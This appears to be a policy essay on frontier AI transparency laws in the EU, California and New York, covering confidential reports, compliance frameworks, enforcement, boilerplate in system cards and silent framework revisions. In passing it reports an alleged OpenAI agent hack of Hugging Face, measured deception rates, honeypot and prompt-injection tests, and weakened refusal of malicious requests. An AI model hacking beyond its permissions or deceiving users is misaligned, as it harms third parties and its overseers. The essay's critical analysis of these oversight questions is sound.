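Because the full report to the EU's AI Office and the public summary are separate documents, the public could learn less even as companies report more. Suppose a company that used to publish a 120-page system card now sends the AI Office a 200-page report and publishes a 15-page summary. It writes 215 pages in total, up from 120, but the public can read only 15 of them.

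The regulator would learn things that outsiders could not have learned from the old card. An official with an unredacted report could spot the kind of omission that METR found in Anthropic's public account of its research speed, and unlike METR, would not need the company's permission to read the report. Companies might also be more candid about dangerous details in a confidential report, since a description of a working jailbreak is safer with a regulator than on a website.

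But a regulator has few people to read the reports. Readers of the o1 card noticed its oddly low scores, for example, but if the report had been confidential, somebody at the AI Office would have had to notice them. The chairs of the EU drafting group called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and thought that many more technical experts were needed. Researchers, business customers and rival companies also use public reports to choose models or improve tests, and they can't do that with reports only a regulator sees.

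The state laws also require confidential reports, though these withhold less from the public. Every three months by default, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. In California a company can choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the regulator must agree to it. Both states exempt these summaries from their public records laws.

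Before 2026, the public rarely saw anything about risks from internal models, so governments are getting mostly new information and the public loses little. Little of this information will become public. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual report with combined, anonymous information, but only about safety incidents. New York's office, whose annual report is due from 2028, may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

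By late 2026, there was little sign that the leading developers had cut their public documents down to the legal minimum. Anthropic's September 2026 system card and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card both went far beyond it. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover some internal models, for which SB 53 requires only a framework and confidential summaries. The EU code permits developers to make less information public, but it is not clear that this has happened.

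### What developers changed

The most direct response to legal requirements was the **compliance framework**, a safety framework that a company writes to meet them. Anthropic has both a Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, and refers to the latter in its system cards.

Having two documents makes some sense, because the company can match one to the law's list of subjects and keep the other for its own aims. It also changes the legal weight of each promise, because SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". A company that puts modest commitments in its compliance framework and ambitious ones in a voluntary policy can probably break an ambitious one without breaching that rule. Readers of a system card therefore need to know which document a test or safeguard belongs to.

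SB 53 still applies to statements in the voluntary policy, however. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, wherever they make them, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This could matter for errors like the one about contractors and weapons filters in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A company that had made such a statement would have a good defence only if it hadn't known about the gap and its ignorance was reasonable.

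OpenAI gathered its system cards and addenda on its Deployment Safety Hub. California's SB 53 lets a company put the required information in a system card, so OpenAI does not need to write a separate report. Using a single site also makes it easier to publish this information "clearly and conspicuously", as the law requires.

Google's framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, published two months after California enacted SB 53, closely matches the summaries the state requires. Meta and xAI, whose reports had been thin or missing in early 2025, published far more in 2026.

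The timing is only weak evidence that the laws affected Meta and xAI, the two companies with the most to improve, because both had also faced public criticism and were releasing more capable models. xAI also published its first card before California had enacted any such law.

### The first alleged breaches

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The dispute was at least partly about how clear the applicable rules were. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that even if they were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

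The Attorney General's office, the only body that can sue for penalties under the law, told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state laws. California does not appear to have announced a finding or penalty over the release since then.

Enforcement is difficult partly because each company writes the rules it must follow. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions such as pausing development, and noted that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. A prosecutor could check whether a company kept a promise to withhold any model that scores above 20% on a test, but almost any decision would satisfy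 a promise to consider appropriate measures.

The penalties are small. California can collect up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company would probably worry more about the publicity or having to hand over internal documents in a lawsuit.

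California's first major case against a frontier developer began with a security incident rather than a report. The state opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

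Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). In the suit, he blames a lack of safeguards for an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

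These are allegations, and the case was less than three weeks old in early December. The state has presented it mainly as a case about unsafe testing, not about a late or incomplete transparency report. But the suit also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), so it could still affect safety documents. If that claim goes to trial, a court may have to decide how closely a company's public account of its safeguards must match what its staff do.

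The public reporting rules also don't cover the incident. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company deploys a model, so the company doesn't have to publish one for a model it is still testing. The public would have to rely on the company's framework, its voluntary reports or a lawsuit to learn what had gone wrong.

### Standard contents, methods and wording

California's lawmakers wanted "standardized" reporting, which could mean that reports cover the same subjects, use the same tests, or follow the same format and phrasing.

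| What becomes standard | What a reader would gain | EU code | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Can see whether a company left a subject out | Yes, in detail | Yes, in outline |
| Methods | Can compare one model's results with another's | Only partly | No |
| Wording | Can find the same information quickly in every report | No | No |

Suppose Larkspur reports that chemists got usable nerve-agent instructions from its model in 3 of 100 attempts, while a rival reports that its model answered 62% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. Both have summarised a risk assessment and its results, as SB 53 requires, but readers couldn't tell from those figures which model was more dangerous. The law therefore leaves them with the same difficulty comparing models that they had in 2023.

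The EU code sets some common requirements for testing. Companies must test with "high scientific and technical rigour", which includes making sure other researchers could reproduce the results, and must compare scores with human performance where possible. But the code doesn't specify a biology test or a pass mark, and each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office receives the methods and samples, so it should be able to tell why two results differ, but readers of the public summaries may not.

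There are good reasons not to write particular tests into law. Tests go out of date when models improve, as Google's older hacking challenges did, and a legislature would struggle to replace them quickly enough. Regulators or a standards body could replace them more easily, though neither state law requires them to.

None of the three sets of rules requires standard wording for the safety report. New York lets its regulator prescribe the form of one document, a disclosure statement that large developers must renew every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but does not cover what its models can do.

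Companies may still converge on similar wording without a rule requiring it, because they must cover the same headings by law. The New York and California reports have the same required contents, so a company can use one text for both. Common headings would help readers find information, whatever companies write under them.

### Whether the minimum becomes the target

The case for a legal minimum is strongest for developers that published least. When xAI published nothing for Grok 3, critics could do little except complain. If a developer released a similar model in California now without a report, and the model met the law's thresholds, the developer would be breaking the law from the first day. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the EU code's minimum standard might also shape what people expect of developers worldwide.

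Weak developers could also improve by adopting practices that others already use. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, the median framework scored 18% and the best, Anthropic's, scored 34%, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The laws already require one of the missing practices, explaining changes to a framework. The researchers complained that outsiders can't tell a sensible revision from a weakening without a record of the changes and the reasons for them. The EU code now requires such a record, and both states require a company to publish its reasons within 30 days of a significant change.

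The worry about the strongest developers is that they could do no more than a legal minimum requires and still look respectable. Wan and colleagues scored five large companies from the Frontier Model Forum, and all five landed in the middle of their transparency index. They suggested that such companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to seek a very good one. A company that thinks this way might treat a legal minimum in much the same way.

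The ban on misleading statements could add to the temptation to publish less. A 200-page report contains many more claims that a prosecutor might challenge than a five-page summary does. SB 53 encourages companies to match or exceed the industry's best practices, but it offers no legal reward for the extra pages. Because companies can also be penalized for breaking their own frameworks, they can reduce their legal risk by promising less in them.

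Anthropic loosened its voluntary commitments in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. This is poor evidence that the law made the company more secretive, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason and the same revision committed it to regular public risk reports.

So far, there is modest evidence that a legal minimum helps the weakest developers, and weaker evidence that it holds back the strongest. Both effects could occur together, which would narrow the gap between companies without giving the public more information on average. Much depends on whether the minimum changes. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks must be as it implements the law. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the emergency office that receives the state's confidential summaries. New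 York's new regulator can require companies to report or publish more without new legislation.

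## Whether required reports turn into boilerplate

A company can meet a reporting requirement by reusing its last report and changing the model's name. **Boilerplate** is text that meets the requirement but contains nothing specific to the model it describes.

Repetition can be useful, though. If Larkspur, the imaginary company, describes its nerve-agent test in the same words for two models in a row, readers can compare the scores without wondering whether the test changed too. A repeated conclusion is more suspicious, because if Larkspur calls the remaining risk acceptable for every model, readers can't tell whether it would ever say otherwise.

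### Swapping the names

One way to spot boilerplate is to replace the model's name in a sentence with another model's name. If the sentence stays true, it is probably boilerplate. This test works best with a model for which you would expect a different answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a paragraph saying that the training data came from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers, and that OpenAI filtered it. The same paragraph, which begins "Like OpenAI's other models", appears with other model names in the GPT-5.2 card and in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). A new reader can learn from it that OpenAI trains on material from its users, but anyone who has read an earlier card learns nothing about GPT-5.6.

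Other sentences do better.

| Company | Claim | Model to swap in | Still true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6's safeguards are "our most robust yet" | Any later model with stronger safeguards | Yes, at its own launch |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time in real traffic | GPT-5.1 | No, its rate was significantly higher |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier" | Claude Fable 5.1 | No, Anthropic says that model advances it |

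The last row shows why the choice of model matters. Anthropic made nearly the same claim about Claude Sonnet 5 a month later, and in July it wrote that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Swapping names among these three models would change little. But the claim would be false of a model that did set a new frontier, so readers can learn from it whether a release did so.

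Anthropic also rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The comparison is much more informative than the rating alone, which could apply to many models.

### What readers learn from OpenAI's updates

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it wrote that its approach to safety was "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The web page introducing the system card contains little else, so someone who reads only that page learns almost nothing about the model.

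The full card is much better. OpenAI reports that the Instant version scored lower than its predecessor on resisting jailbreaks, partly because of grading errors and partly because it handled some requests for illicit help worse. It also refused fewer requests for sexual text, and OpenAI added other safeguards in ChatGPT to compensate. When images were missing from a task, the Thinking version was at first more likely than earlier models to make up an answer, partly because some prompts required an answer in a strict format.

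"Largely the same" was a fair description of the safeguards but not of the model. If a company keeps the same filters while the model behind them gets better at hacking, the product may become more dangerous even though every sentence about the filters is still true.

OpenAI made it easier to see what had changed when it documented GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. It again called its approach "similar to previous models", but added in the same sentence that this was its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in hacking. It applied those safeguards because the model had met all of OpenAI's warning thresholds and the company couldn't rule out that it had reached that level.

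In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the models could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that they remained "on the cusp" of being able to. The matching passage in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card is almost identical but omits this sentence. OpenAI doesn't explain there whether it had become more worried, less worried, or was just shortening the text.

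GPT-6.1 Terra has an addendum instead of its own card, but the addendum is organised around tests of Terra. A cheaper model that can do the same work as GPT-6 Astra needs its own safety tests and can't rely on Astra's results, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* claims that Terra matches Astra on a test of computer use at a tenth of the price per token. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, has the usual heading on training data, but it also has headings that the GPT-5.2 card lacks, including one on whether the model declines to exploit a honeypot, a weakness that testers plant as bait.

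Repeated wording can also hide a change in the results. Zvi noted in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on OpenAI's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to hijack the model, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The GPT-5.6 card appears to report the same test, with the same scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it now lists GPT-5.5 at 100%, so it no longer shows a regression.

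The most likely explanation is in a note OpenAI repeats across its cards, that scores for older models come from their latest versions and "may vary slightly". OpenAI may have improved GPT-5.5 after launch, or it may have fixed a fault in the test. Readers can't tell from the note which one happened.

### Results a company would rather not report

The Claude Opus 5.5 card of September 2026 contains several findings that Anthropic had little commercial reason to advertise. Anthropic reports that when it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards it uses in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any it evaluated. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did worse than Claude Opus 5 on requests about surveillance and influence operations. In single exchanges, it gave slightly fewer harmless responses, mainly because of questions about illegal substances.

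None of these sentences would still be true if they named a different model. They also help readers decide what to do. For example, a company that plans to run Opus 5.5 as an agent now knows that it should probably add its own protections. The sentence that reports the low refusal rate also reports a welcome result, that Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate. The two results may have the same cause, since a model that is more willing to help will tend to help some of the wrong people.

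The executive summary gives the direction of most of these changes but not their size. "Slightly lower" could mean a drop of half a percentage point or three points, and readers have to look further into the card to find out which.

Naming a test without giving its result is closer to boilerplate, since any company could write that it ran a test and learned from it. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi complained that Google often did this in its overview for Gemini 3 Pro. He also found several instances in Anthropic's roughly 150-page card for Claude Opus 4.5.

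### Company filings and slavery statements

Safety reports haven't been required for long enough to show whether they will get worse. Older disclosure laws offer some evidence. In the United States, public companies have had to describe their main risks in their annual reports since 2005.

*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) examines American annual reports from 1996 to 2013. Over that period, the reports became longer and less specific. More of their text consisted of phrases common to many companies, and companies carried over more from their own previous reports. The paper sorts the text into 150 topics and finds that three of them, including risk factors, accounted for virtually all of the growth in length. New requirements from regulators explained most of that growth.

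Investors still learned something from the more specific reports, even though the evidence above seems to strongly support the worry about boilerplate. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, measured how often companies mentioned particular names, places, dates and amounts in their risk sections. The stock market reacted more strongly to the more specific sections, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' risks. The benefit may fade with time. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, found that investors reacted less to unexpected risk disclosures after the 2008 financial crisis than before it.

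Repetition in company filings even made some changes more informative. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, compared each company's filings with its earlier ones from 1995 to 2014. Companies that changed their wording tended to do worse afterwards. An investor who bet against them and bought the companies that kept their wording could have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models predict. The gains were largest for changes to the risk section. Share prices barely moved when the filings came out, so most investors had apparently not noticed the changes.

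Laws against modern slavery are a less encouraging precedent. Britain's 2015 law requires large companies to publish an annual statement on forced labour in their business and supply chains, but a company can comply by saying it has taken no steps. Australia's 2018 law specifies what each statement must cover, but was passed without fines. *Paper Promises?* (2022), a study by the Human Rights Law Centre and academic partners, examined the first statements of 102 companies in four sectors with known problems, such as rubber gloves from Malaysia. It found that 77% did not cover all the required subjects and 52% did not identify obvious risks in their supply chains.

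A follow-up, *Broken Promises* (2022), examined 92 companies' second-year statements. The figures had improved to 66% and 43%, but the companies had left more than half of their first-year promises unfulfilled. The study's partners campaign for stronger laws and deliberately chose risky sectors, so the percentages don't describe Australian companies in general.

The most important difference between company filings and AI system cards is that filings warn investors about risk, while system cards usually argue that the risk is acceptably low. A bank can protect itself from lawsuits by listing every conceivable risk, so its boilerplate tends to contain too many warnings. An AI developer's boilerplate is more likely to offer too much reassurance, which is worse for readers who rely on it.

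AI developers also know more about their subject. A clothing company may not know who picked its cotton, but OpenAI can test its own model before writing about it. A new model can also differ from its predecessor far more than a bank changes in a year, so unchanged text should be harder to justify. But researchers could study thousands of companies and use share prices to check whether anyone had learned anything from their reports. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and there is no comparable measure of whether a system card has made anyone safer.

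### Changes that companies didn't announce

Readers of AI safety frameworks, like investors comparing two filings, have to look for changes between versions. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measured how much the companies' own explanations help. The study collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and split them into individual commitments, such as a promise to run a certain test or to publish its result.

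Zhu traced 710 of these commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, a threshold, who had to act, or how strongly the company had bound itself. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

For eight of the revisions, the company had published an account. These contained 392 material changes:

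- The company announced 140 of them clearly.
- It pointed vaguely to another 134, for example by naming the kind of commitment without saying what had happened to it.
- It did not mention the remaining 118.

The share of silent changes therefore depends on how one treats the vague ones:

strict rate = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

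For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for the speed of AI research had referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress compared with 2020 to 2024. The revised version referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Someone skimming the two versions could easily miss that outsiders no longer have a figure to check.

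Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. When the 173 new commitments are included, just under half of the material changes loosened something. It is more worrying that companies identified weakenings less often than strengthenings. On the strict count, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer that they were hiding anything, since the people who write these accounts may be keener to describe what they have added.

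The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When different Claude models recoded a sample, the strict rate fell by a few points. Whether an announcement is vague or clear is also a matter of judgement, so the lenient rate is a useful comparison, and even 30% is a large share of changes to miss.

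System cards, which Zhu did not study, have the same problem, as the missing sentence about biological harm shows. Readers tend to skip familiar text, but a change in it can matter a great deal. In February 2026, Anthropic corrected the Claude Opus 4.6 card by adding the word "frontier" to a restated promise, so that it covered only "all future frontier models" more capable than Opus 4.5. The change could exempt a cheap model that was more capable than Opus 4.5 but far from the frontier. Anthropic quotes both versions in its change log and explains that the correction restored the original wording, so readers can judge the change.

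Zhu proposes that the law should require companies to list every material change to a commitment and its direction. The current duties to explain a revision don't require such a list. The strict rate was no lower for revisions made after California's law took effect (67%, against 60% before). A redline, a copy with every edit marked, would provide most of the information Zhu wants listed. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven framework revisions, but not for the largest.

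Developers could do the same for system cards. A redline of the GPT-5.4 Thinking card against the GPT-5.2 card would let readers skip the training-data paragraph and show them the deleted sentence about biology. Repeated wording would then be useful, because readers can find meaningful changes more easily when a company avoids needless rewriting.

### Whether liability makes reports vague

Stronger laws might make the text worse. The argument runs as follows:

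1. A company can be punished for a false statement about risk or for breaking its own published framework.
2. A specific statement is easier to prove false than a vague one.
3. The law does not punish a company for being vague.
4. Companies write their reports to reduce their legal risk.
5. Required reports will therefore become vague.

The second premise is hard to dispute, since a prosecutor can test a claim that filters block 97% of dangerous requests but has almost no way to disprove a claim of "robust safeguards."

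The fourth premise is only partly true, because companies also write for customers, researchers and their own staff. Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 results nine months after California's law took effect, and it had also raised its rating of misalignment risk that summer. A company that cared only about lawsuits would be unlikely to do either.

American company filings suggest that liability can even improve disclosures. Since 1995, US law has given companies some protection from lawsuits over their forecasts if they include meaningful warnings. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) found that while risk disclosure was voluntary, companies in greater danger of being sued disclosed more risks, updated their wording more and wrote more readably. When disclosure became compulsory, the gap closed because the other companies improved. The result may not carry over to California's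 AI law, which excuses reasonable statements made in good faith but gives no extra protection to specific ones.

The third premise is the easiest for lawmakers to change. If a law requires a number, a company that leaves it out breaks the law, so vagueness is no longer the safe choice. Numbers also let readers check a company's summary. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 73% of a set of simulated network attacks and GPT-5.2 Thinking passed 47%. The results table lists no GPT-5.2 result for four of the 15 exercises, and the 47% matches the table only if those four count as failures. On the 11 exercises with results for both models, GPT-5.2 passed seven (64%) and GPT-5.4 passed ten (91%). Both models look more capable on this comparison. A reader could not have made it if OpenAI had reported only that performance "improved."

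Numbers can become boilerplate too. The three GPT-5.6 models scored 100%, 100% and 99.9% on the prompt-injection test, so the scores barely distinguish them. If a law required developers to report this score, they would publish a precise but nearly useless figure every time, which is another reason to let regulators replace outdated tests.

Outside review is a different answer to the argument, because someone other than the company writes or checks the text. An evaluator risks less than the company does by making specific statements about the company's model. It can also object when a technically accurate phrase leaves out the important part, as METR did with Anthropic's account of its research speed. The Opus 5.5 card includes a summary that METR (2026) drafted after ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.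 METR states these terms at the top and says there that it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies.

That is better than a company describing its own results, but it's a weak check on the wording that matters most for liability, because nobody outside the company was verifying its claim about its own thresholds. The EU code's detailed requirements would make a vague report harder to write, but the public summary could still be as vague as the company likes unless officials who have read the full version are willing to object.
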